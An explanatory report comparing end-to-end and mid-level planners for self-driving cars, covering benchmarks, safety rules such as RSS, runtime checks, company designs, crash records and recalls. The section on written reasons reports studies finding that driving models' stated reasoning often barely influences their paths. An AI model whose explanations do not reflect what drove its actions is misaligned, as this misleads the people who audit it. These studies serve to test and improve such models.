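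Camera-only systems have also reached PLUTO's level on NAVSIM. The benchmark's reference systems scored at most 84.00, below PLUTO. But ReDrive, which learned from video without any perception tasks, scored 91.0 on the first version of NAVSIM, higher than PLUTO scored when given both the true scene and camera input.

### EMMA against planners that read boxes

In 2024, Waymo compared the two kinds of input on its own recordings of real driving. Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA by adapting a small version of Gemini. EMMA receives images from the cameras around the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's past positions written as text. It gets no map, lidar or boxes. It writes the car's future positions as pairs of numbers.

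The baselines were MotionLM and Wayformer, two Waymo models that normally forecast how road users will move from boxes, lanes and traffic lights. Hwang and colleagues improved both and added the route command so that the models could plan for Waymo's own car. The table gives the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions.

| Model | After 1 second | After 3 seconds | After 5 seconds |
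|---|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.045 | 0.266 | 0.696 |
| Wayformer | 0.046 | 0.252 | 0.628 |
| EMMA, same training data | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.681 |
| EMMA, with extra training data | 0.030 | 0.225 | 0.610 |
| EMMA, with extra data and written reasoning | 0.027 | 0.203 | 0.543 |

With the same driving data, EMMA was better than both baselines over short distances, but after five seconds it was 8% worse than Wayformer. It was clearly better than both only after training on Waymo's internal collection of 24 million examples, about 50 times as many as in the public dataset. The baselines were not trained on the extra data, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have improved as much.

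MotionLM received an unusually good scene description, which favoured the baseline. As with nuPlan, an offline perception system produced the boxes using lidar, and people prepared the lane map by hand.

EMMA's best result came from writing an explanation before the path, giving the position of each important road user, what it was doing, and a decision such as "keep speed, then brake". This improved planning by 6.7% on Waymo's internal data. A general description of the weather and the road made no difference. Putting the explanation after the path made no significant difference either, so EMMA could write the path first and skip the explanation to save time. This suggests that the explanation helped mainly as an extra training target, much as PerceptionRNN was meant to help ChauffeurNet.

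All of these are open-loop results, and on that kind of test the ChauffeurNet model that drove worst scored better than the one that drove best. A second EMMA experiment, on the public nuScenes dataset, shows that a model can do well on such a test with very little information. EMMA's average error over three seconds was 0.32 metres, while a small network that received only the car's own past motion, and no images, had an error of 0.35 metres. Tang and colleagues report that the same kind of network succeeded on none of the 220 routes in Bench2Drive.

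Hwang and colleagues report other limitations of EMMA. It processes at most four frames, so it can't remember a pedestrian who disappeared behind a van some time ago. Testing it in closed loop requires simulated camera images, which take a lot of computation to produce. The objects it reports aren't guaranteed to be consistent with the path it plans. A faster version produces three plans per second, and at 50 kilometres per hour a car travels 4.6 metres between them.

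### A much larger gap in an open-loop study

Khanzada and Kwon's *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap* (June 2026) seems to contradict the swap experiment. They trained networks on 9,417 simulated driving routes to predict a car's next six positions, then measured the error in the sixth position on 1,494 other routes.

| Network | Final error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Camera images, trained only on the path | 1.815 |
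| Same input, with a network built around road users | 1.716 |
| Same network, with labels for road users during training | 1.223 |
| True state of the road users as input | 0.174 |

The labels covered where each road user was, which ones mattered for the car's path, and how those would move. Training with these labels cut the error by 29% compared with the same network without them, and the error fell on 1,417 of the 1,494 routes. When the team left out either the labels for which road users mattered or those for future movement, nearly all of the gain disappeared. The network's forecasts of other road users were poor, with final errors of more than 9 metres, but learning to make them still improved its predictions for the car itself.

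Even with this help, the camera network's error was seven times that of the network given the true state. But in the swap experiment, the true scene added only a few points.

The two studies measure different things, since a plan can end a metre from the recorded position without causing an infraction. The true state may also predict these recordings especially well, because the driver in simulated datasets like this one is usually a program that reads the true state. A network with the same input can learn the program's rules almost exactly. A human driver's decisions would be harder to predict from boxes alone.

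Khanzada and Kwon warn that their results don't establish anything about closed-loop safety. Their study does support using readable labels in training, even for a car that will drive with cameras only. They tested this in simulation, as *Bench2Drive-Plan* did with its swap, so most of the controlled evidence on both sides comes from CARLA.

### Rare events on real roads

Boxes and lanes should fall short in rare situations, and Waymo has published a test made up of them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 segments selected from millions of miles of driving. They include people directing traffic around construction sites, animals and furniture on the road, and cyclists losing control. Such events make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving.

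Distance from the recorded path is a poor measure here, because there may be several good ways to avoid a falling scooter. Instead, trained raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, taking off points for danger, illegal manoeuvres, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. A planner's path earns the score s of a rated path if it stays close to it. Outside that tolerance, the score drops quickly:

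score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here r is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the tolerance, calculated separately along and across the road, and the larger value is used. At normal city speeds, the tolerance three seconds ahead is up to 1 metre across the road and 4 metres along it. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 has r = 1.2 and scores 6.3. The planner gets the best of its three scores, averaged over two moments, with a minimum of 4.

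The six challenge entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored within a narrow range, from 7.54 to 7.99. The best, Poutine, adapts a general vision-language model and trains it with this score as the reward. Several entries that stayed closer to the recorded driver got worse scores from the raters.

Planners that need boxes and lanes can't take the test directly, because the dataset supplies only camera images, a route command and the car's own motion. But Xu and colleagues used such a planner to build the test. For each scene, a model such as Wayformer generated up to 64 candidate paths from detected objects, the map and forecasts. Raters then picked three to score, at least one of which had to be good. A model that reads boxes and lanes could therefore propose an acceptable path in these rare scenes, at least in those that made it into the dataset, but it took people who could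 watch the video to identify that path.

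## Does an intermediate representation make driving decisions easier to check?

Bansal and colleagues saw it as an advantage that people can read their drawings, and Waymo gives safety validation as one reason for keeping objects and lanes in its current model. The argument is that people can read what the planner received, engineers can change one element of the scene and see whether the plan changes, and software can test a planned path against explicit rules before the car follows it.

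### Reading the planner's input

If ChauffeurNet steers into a parked car, engineers can look at the drawings the planner received in the seconds before the crash. If the parked car's rectangle is missing or misplaced, the perception system made the error; otherwise, the planner did. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) points out that the cause of a failure is harder to find in a system that drives from sensor data, because perception adds its own uncertainty.

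The drawing does not explain the planner's choice, though. ChauffeurNet turns the drawing into a learned embedding before it picks a position. The heatmaps show which other positions had a high probability, but not why. With a hand-written planner, engineers can list the cost terms for each candidate path and see which term determined the choice. With a readable input, they can tell which module failed, but if it is a neural network, they still have to find out what it responded to.

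### Changing one thing in the scene

One way to find out is to edit the scene and run the planner again, as Bansal and colleagues did when they removed stop signs from the drawing. Gerstenecker and colleagues used the method much more widely. Their planner, PlanT 2.0, drives in CARLA from a list of the true objects and a small drawn road map, and it learned by copying the rule-based PDM-Lite. It scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, against 86.77 for the best sensor-based system and 97.02 for PDM-Lite. Editing its input still exposed serious faults:

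- They moved a construction site out of the car's lane, to the opposite lane or the roadside. The planner swerved as if the site still blocked its way. When they removed the cones and left only the warning sign, it did not react at all.
- They turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees while it waited to pass an obstacle, with traffic coming the other way. The planned speed jumped to normal driving. PDM-Lite only pulls out when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned car always meant a clear road.
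- They placed the car less than 6 metres from a parked vehicle that was about to pull out. The planner chose 36 km/h, because its training data contained no vehicle that pulled out so late.

Tests that edit a scene show what a planner relies on but not how often that reliance causes a crash, because the edited scene may rarely occur. Someone also has to think of the right edit.

Researchers can also erase an object from camera images, but this takes far more work than in ChauffeurNet's input, where it means leaving one rectangle out of five pictures. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested driving models that write down a reason before they output a path. To erase the object each model had named as its reason, they used software to locate it and trace its outline from frame to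 frame, and people corrected the outlines by hand. An image-editing network, chosen from three candidates with the help of five human raters, then filled in the background. The team discarded a scene if any trace of the object remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. The final set of 425 cases across three models took 3,246 outlines.

The difference is smaller in simulation, where engineers can delete a car before the simulator renders the images.

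### Reasons written by end-to-end systems

A driving model's written reason may have had no influence on its path, even though it seems to offer more than a drawing by naming a cause, such as a pedestrian entering the crosswalk. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that write out their reasoning, notes that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text.

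Waymo's EMMA can write its explanation after the path instead of before it with little loss in planning quality, but an explanation written after the path can't have influenced it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that EMMA's plans are hard to verify, both on the road and afterwards, because nothing guarantees that the plans match the objects and reasons in its output.

Manalu and colleagues tested the influence of the text directly in four models. They kept the images fixed, rewrote the model's own reasoning, and let the model plan from the altered text. One rewrite turned a nudge to the left around a stopped truck into a nudge to the right. Any change of wording can shift a path a little, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted it:

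effect of meaning = D(path after the rewrite, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

D is the distance between two paths. Changing the meaning of the model's stated reason moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, but a model that acted on its stated reason should also change its path substantially when "left" becomes "right" in that reason.

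An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), found similar evidence. Removing the reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing the car's motion data and navigation command lowered them a lot. Manalu and colleagues object that the study compared models trained with and without reasoning, so it could not show whether a given model's path depends on the reasoning it writes.

Models can also be wrong about what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on 7,285 questions about causes. In a typical scene, a green light lets the car proceed and a vehicle parked on the shoulder has no effect on it. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The team also told the models that something in the scene was different and compared their new paths with reference paths.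 Most models overreacted or kept to their original path. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths, though with so few models the comparison could have detected only a strong correlation.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to reward the model during training for reasoning that fits its action. This reward has the same weight as the reward for an accurate path. A separate critic scores the fit, so the critic's accuracy limits how well the method can work.

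### A rule for following distance

Software can check a path against a rule if it has the path and the positions and speeds of the other road users. It doesn't need the planner's reason for choosing the path.

The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye as an alternative to proving safety by mileage, which takes billions of miles and has to be repeated after any change to the planning software. RSS turns common-sense duties, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas.

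The formula for following another car covers a bad but plausible case. The car ahead brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes less hard. The gap is safe if the two still don't touch:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the car ahead. ρ is the response time, a the highest acceleration during that time, b_min the least braking that the car behind will then apply, and b_max the hardest braking expected of the car ahead. Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of at least 4 m/s² behind and at most 8 m/s² ahead:

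- distance covered during the response time at constant speed: 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres
- extra distance from accelerating: ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres
- braking distance of the car behind, now at 16 m/s: 16² / 8 = 32 metres
- braking distance of the car ahead: 15² / 16 = 14.06 metres

The safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 metres. If the gap falls below that, the car behind may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during its response time, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again.

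Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of this proof in KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems, and a way to turn the proved model into Python code that keeps the guarantee. No comparable proof exists for ChauffeurNet's network.

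The guarantee depends on assumptions, such as that the car ahead will brake no harder than 8 m/s². Assuming that it could stop instantly would cover harder braking but raise the safe distance to 39.75 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to set the assumed values.

The rule also depends on measurements. If the perception system estimates the speed of the car ahead at 16 m/s when it is really 15, the formula gives a minimum gap of 23.75 metres, and a gap of 24 metres passes the check when it should fail.

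A pure end-to-end system does not output the other car's position or speed, so software can't apply the formula to its path without a separate perception system. End-to-end systems with structured intermediate outputs, such as UniAD, do output them. The check works even if UniAD's boxes didn't influence its path, as long as they are accurate. Rule-based checking is therefore a reason to have a scene description somewhere in the car, but not to make the planner work only from it.

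### What the checks achieved

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, measured the effect of such checks on a mid-to-mid policy at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. Their planner learned from 300 hours of human driving, with perturbed examples like ChauffeurNet's. Before the car follows a path, software checks three things:

- whether the car can physically follow it
- whether it breaks a traffic rule or leaves the road
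- whether it comes too close to the forecast positions of other road users

If the network's path fails the checks, the software generates alternatives along the lanes, such as keeping the current speed or making an emergency stop. It drops those that fail the same checks and picks the remaining one closest to the network's path.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With checks |
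|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the recorded driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checks removed 95% of collisions but slowed the driving. There was still about one collision every 217 miles, although the count includes any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, another road user or the road's edge. Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the time. That distance is far too short to measure how often the car would crash.

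The checks also helped the team find faults in the network, because a failed check shows what was wrong with a path. The network cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as if they were ordinary in size. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights, which Vitelli and colleagues blame on the perturbed training examples.

Some failures got past the checks. In one simulated case, the car was driving close to the centre line, which no rule forbade, when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. By then, even the fallback path passed uncomfortably close to that vehicle.

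Bansal and colleagues suggest excluding some pixels from ChauffeurNet's heatmaps, an untested idea that would apply the rules earlier, while the network builds its path. Besides enforcing the speed limit, this could keep each position inside an allowed area, such as a strip around a reference path, without a second planner. But the network picks one position at a time, so a series of permitted positions could still bring the car too close to a queue of traffic to stop in time.

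### When the check and the planner share an error

If the perception system misses a pedestrian, ChauffeurNet may plan a path through them, and a check that uses the same list of road users will approve it. SafetyNet's simulations could not reveal this problem because they took the scene from recorded perception output. Any pedestrian missing from the recording was also missing from the simulation.

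PlanT 2.0 shows the same weakness. On some rural roads, oncoming vehicles cut into the car's lane on a bend, and the car has to move over. The model's input left out the roadside fences, so the car hit them repeatedly. A rule check using that input would have approved those paths. PDM-Lite, which had information about the fences, left room for them.

RSS does not solve this because it covers only planning decisions. For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object, which is hard to achieve when fog or dirt affects several sensors at once.

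In December 2025, Waymo described an onboard validation layer, separate from the car's generative model, that verifies the model's trajectories. In August 2026, Waymo added that the layer is itself AI-based and checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as "a hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo contrasts this approach with pure end-to-end systems, whose failures are hard to explain.

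Waymo calls the layer independent, but it also says in the December post that the part of the model that generates trajectories produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, one mistake about the scene could affect both the plan and the check. Waymo does not say in either post what else the layer uses or how often it overrides a plan. Waymo does say that the layer incorporates reinforcement learning, and a learned check is harder to prove correct than a formula like the one for following distance.

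### Switching to a second planner

In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (October 2026), Janssen, Braat and colleagues proposed a system that adds a rule-based check to an end-to-end driver. They call it a dual-process approach, after the theory that people think both intuitively and by slower reasoning. The intuitive part is TransFuser++, which plans from a camera and lidar and also outputs bounding boxes.

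The check builds a map of risk around the car. Each road user adds risk that falls off with distance, and lane markings, junctions and road edges add more. Written rules set how much risk each one adds. For example, the car normally has the right of way at a green light, but a rule with higher priority removes that right if an ambulance will reach the junction within 10 seconds. If the highest risk along TransFuser++'s path exceeds a threshold, a second planner takes over and searches for the path with the least risk.

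The check was tested in 160 CARLA runs in which a car or an ambulance ran a red light, with different speeds, distances and junctions. TransFuser++ hit the other vehicle in 48 runs without the check and in 5 with it. But in 7 other runs at one of the junctions, the second planner swerved more sharply than the car could follow, and the car hit a tree or fence. TransFuser v6, a newer end-to-end system from Nguyen and colleagues' work on LEAD, had no check and hit the other vehicle in 8 runs and nothing else.

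The simulator told the check the other vehicle's true speed, its lane and whether it was an ambulance, an advantage the check would not have on a road. The check took its boxes from TransFuser++, however, so it could share that system's errors. The combined system also ran slower than real time.

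## What do companies use on public roads today?

When Waymo published ChauffeurNet in December 2018, its public fleet used a different planner, which compared many possible manoeuvres at every moment using both machine learning and explicit reasoning. Waymo replaced that planner with ChauffeurNet only for drives on a private test track. Seven years later, Waymo described a system in which neural networks have a much larger role and perception and planning are trained together.

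### Waymo's current model

In its December 2025 post, Waymo describes the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects, their attributes and learned embeddings, quickly enough for sudden reactions.
- A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and its own driving data, interprets camera images of rare or complex scenes, such as the burning vehicle described earlier.
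- A world decoder takes the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car.

During training, error signals pass back from the decoder through the whole model, which makes it an end-to-end system with structured intermediate outputs. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the decoder receiving objects and sensor embeddings from the encoder, along with embeddings from the language model, so its input is not limited to boxes and lanes.

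Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, explained the reasons in an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He said engineers can't "just enumerate a set of variables" that would be enough for good driving. This is also the main objection to ChauffeurNet's input. The separate encoder is there for speed and accuracy, because a language model that reasons word by word may respond too late when something appears from behind a parked car, or misjudge its position.

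Waymo's full model is too big to run in a car, so the company trains large versions of it to drive, simulate traffic and evaluate driving, and then trains smaller networks to reproduce what the large ones do. The network in the car has the same overall structure as the large model.

### Why Waymo keeps objects and lanes

Waymo gives three reasons for keeping compact, readable outputs beside the embeddings:

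1. They allow software to check the car's decisions for correctness and safety as it drives.
2. They make realistic closed-loop simulation efficient at very large scale.
3. They provide verifiable feedback for judging driving and for reinforcement learning.

The reward in Waymo's 2022 experiments illustrates the third reason. It penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle. Computing that penalty requires the other vehicle's position in metres, which an embedding does not supply directly.

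This list doesn't include Bansal and colleagues' first reason for mid-level input, which is that the network needs fewer examples. By the time of the post, Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, so the company had less need for a network that could learn ordinary driving from few examples.

### What survives of ChauffeurNet

Waymo doesn't say whether the current model descends from ChauffeurNet, so the comparison is one of ideas.

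| | ChauffeurNet | Waymo Foundation Model |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the planning part | Drawn pictures of the scene | Objects and embeddings from two encoders |
| Planning errors adjust | Only the planner | The whole model |
| Other road users | A network forecasts them beside the planned path | The world decoder forecasts them and plans the path |
| Output | A trajectory | A trajectory, which a separate layer checks |
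| Main source of driving data | Human drivers | Waymo's own driverless cars |

Companies still use the readable scene description, the forecasts and the trajectory output, but they no longer limit the planner's input to the readable description. Bansal and colleagues had allowed for this change in 2018.

Waymo still trains on bad situations but gets them differently. For ChauffeurNet, Bansal and colleagues added small errors to good human drives. Now a network that Waymo calls the Critic searches the driverless cars' recordings for poor decisions, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training examples. This resembles DAgger, which Bansal and colleagues had avoided because it meant letting a poor policy drive a real car, whereas Waymo now has a good policy.

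### Waymo's objection to pure end-to-end systems

In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end designs don't meet Waymo's "safety bar" for a fleet as large as its own. He argued that even the largest models make things up, and a car can't retry when that happens. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* adds that Waymo had tried the same tools as its rivals, but reports no test results.

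Waymo's objection to end-to-end driving is limited to networks that map pixels to steering commands with no intermediate output to check. In the blog post that accompanied the interview, Waymo also rejects the older approach of many small modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for green lights. It prefers a few large models because these let data, instead of brittle human assumptions, determine what is relevant. Advocates of end-to-end driving make the same argument.

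Waymo also claims that safe driverless operation needs lidar and radar as well as cameras, and that detailed maps help. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) quotes another claim, that gradually improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit". All of these claims favour Waymo commercially. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also benefit it because of its head start in testing and data.

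### Tesla's case

Tesla's public argument comes mainly from Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI software. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces his post about Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD uses a single network that takes camera images, the car's motion, sound, maps and navigation data, and outputs control commands.

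One of his reasons is that human values are hard to write down and easier to learn from data. In his example, a large puddle lies ahead and the oncoming lane is visibly empty, so the car has to weigh driving through the water against crossing into the other lane. Teslarati quotes him as saying, "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems." This is a good argument against hand-written cost functions, but ChauffeurNet also learned such trade-offs from human drivers, and could have learned this one if its drawing had included puddles.

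Elluswamy's second example is a stronger objection to a mid-level representation. Some chickens want to cross the road, while some geese only want to stay where they are. The representation would show both groups as boxes labelled as birds, with no obvious field for what they intend. He argues that the boundary between perception and planning is badly defined in such cases, and that learned embeddings pass the information on better.

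He also describes the cost of leaving out the compact description. If seven cameras each record 36 frames a second at 5 million pixels, and the network uses the last 30 seconds in patches of 5 by 5 pixels, it receives

7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion patches

Elluswamy puts the network's total input at about 2 billion tokens. The network has to reduce these to two outputs, steering and acceleration, without learning false causes. ChauffeurNet's designers had the same worry about a much smaller input, a few dots marking the car's past positions. Tesla relies on selecting useful examples from its customers' cars, which Elluswamy says generate 500 years of driving every day, about 3,000 times ChauffeurNet's entire dataset.

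### Wayve's case

Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, sells driving software to carmakers such as Nissan. Fortune (2025) describes Wayve's system as a neural network that takes raw sensor data, followed by deep-learning models that handle the driving. Elon Musk was not convinced when he first heard about this approach. Tesla used rules and separate modules until it switched to this approach around 2023.

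In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's CEO, Alex Kendall, says that the company's customers want different applications and that building a separate network for each would overload it. He says it's cheaper to spread the cost of one large, general model and adapt it quickly. Wayve also argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities.

How much adaptation a new car needs has to be measured. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a new sensor layout alone made a policy that read learned embeddings fail until they retrained it or converted the embeddings. Wayve's network may cope better because it can train on many vehicles, but Kendall's argument depends on retraining for a new car being easy.

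### Mobileye's case for separate components

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, describe the dispute in terms of bias and variance. Bias is error from a design that can't represent everything that matters, and variance is error from learning too closely from a limited set of examples. Describing the scene as road users, lanes and obstacles reduces variance but adds bias, since the description may leave out something important. An end-to-end network avoids that bias but needs far more data to reduce its variance. It still has some bias because the car's computer limits the network's size.

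Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz doubt that more data will be enough, because the remaining failures become rarer as a system improves. Suppose that 1,000 different rare situations each cause a failure once in a billion hours of driving. Together they cause one failure every million hours, so a million cars each driving an hour a day would have about one failure a day. Mobileye's target is 10 million hours between failures, so the company would have to fix about 900 of the situations. They estimate that this would take around three years, even if every fix works and causes no new problem.

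Their estimate assumes a new situation every day, but each fix leaves fewer situations to discover. The expected time is

1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days

or more than six years. They concede that nobody knows how rare situations are really distributed, so the true figure could be better or worse.

Waymo was their evidence that the bias of an engineered system can be small enough. That was a reasonable reading in 2024, but Waymo has since described a model that passes embeddings between its parts and is trained end-to-end. Its record now supports a mixed design at least as much as a strictly modular one.

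Mobileye's own system keeps its parts more separate. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation as layers that engineers develop independently. The system also uses hand-written safety rules (RSS) and a crowdsourced map alongside its learned parts. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Mobileye is adding a layer for slower, general reasoning about context, above the one that computes trajectories in real time. General Motors also favours a compound design, which GM's *Compound AI* (2026) presents as a middle path between modular systems and pure end-to-end learning.

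Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, propose a way to learn rare cases faster. An AI agent called Meteor studies a network's failures and names a type of situation s, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. It then finds or generates many variations, G(s), and training concentrates on the type with the highest average error:

min over θ of max over s of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

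Here f_θ is the network, x is its input, y is the correct output and ℓ is the error. This formula does not require separate components, so a company with an end-to-end system could use the same method.

### How different the designs are

Understanding AI argues that both sides exaggerate the differences. Waymo trains its model end-to-end, as Tesla and Wayve do. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo calls "end-to-end" a training strategy that a modular system can also use. The article concludes that without the sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would be very similar to its rivals'.

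Tesla's system also has readable outputs. Elluswamy says the network can produce a 3D reconstruction of the surroundings in about 220 milliseconds, and that a small version of a model that reasons in words already runs in FSD version 14. He presents these outputs as ways to debug the network and says they can sometimes serve as steps in its reasoning. In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz had already asked why Tesla's screen shows the driver a scene of road users if the network drives without producing one. They suspected that learning to output the scene also helps train the network. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which Understanding AI cautiously compares to Waymo's encoder.

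The companies still differ in how they use the readable outputs. Waymo uses them in simulation, in training and to check plans. Tesla has described using them for debugging and reasoning, but the post does not describe a separate check on the network's plans.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's safety page compares the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

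| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The reduction is largest at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of 404. It's smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these include cases where another driver hits a Waymo car from behind.

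Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The method has passed peer review. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the injury figure to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. It does not adjust for the time of day. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with actual traffic rather than with a careful driver.

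The human figures leave out freeways. The mileage is also too low to measure deaths well, because at the rate Gottschalk and colleagues give for Germany, an average driver would cause fewer than two fatal accidents over the same distance.

### Recalls and investigations

Waymo's recent problems involve situations that boxes and lanes describe poorly. On 19 November 2026, the company filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

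One Waymo recall covers intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer until something briefly blocked the officer from view. The car had apparently recognized the officer's signal but seems not to have kept it in memory. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

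The other recall covers closed freeway lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the California regulator's account. Three cars separately drove into construction zones near Burlingame, and another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall for the same kind of failure, after cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed.

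On 6 November, NHTSA also began to examine whether Waymo's earlier software update had fixed the problem of its cars driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Two federal agencies are separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

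Tesla's record comes mostly from cars with a person at the wheel. In June 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver was reportedly using a driver-assistance system. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes of this kind since 2016. The early ones involve software from before Tesla switched to end-to-end driving, so the total doesn't count only end-to-end failures. NHTSA opened another investigation in September 2026, into Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi, but Holt's *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* (2026) reports that it concerns how Tesla certified the vehicle.

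### Why fleet records can't settle the design question

Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's customer cars differ in almost everything that affects crashes.

| | Waymo robotaxis | Tesla customer cars using FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps made in advance | Navigation maps |
| Where they drive | Selected areas of certain cities | Wherever their owners go |
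| Human help | Remote staff can advise the car | A driver who must take over when needed |

A Tesla's collision in fog may be due to the lack of lidar rather than the lack of a scene description, and a Waymo car's success at a complicated junction may be due to its map. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

Driver supervision also distorts the comparison. Tesla drivers prevent some crashes by braking when the software makes a mistake, and contribute to others by not paying attention. Tesla's crash rate therefore measures the software and the driver together. Counting how often drivers intervene would isolate the software better, but drivers differ in how early they step in.

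Even Waymo's record doesn't come from a single design. Its cars had driven more than 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to Tsui, which is over 60% of the 271 million, and the software changed along the way. The recalls are also hard to interpret. A police officer's signal is a standard example of what boxes and lanes leave out, but Waymo's decoder also receives embeddings and the output of a vision-language model. Without a public account of what went wrong inside the system, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the decoder lacked the information or misused it.

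A fair test would run both designs in the same cars, with the same sensors and maps, on the same streets. Waymo says it has tried pure end-to-end systems, so it is well placed to run that test, but it has published only its conclusion.
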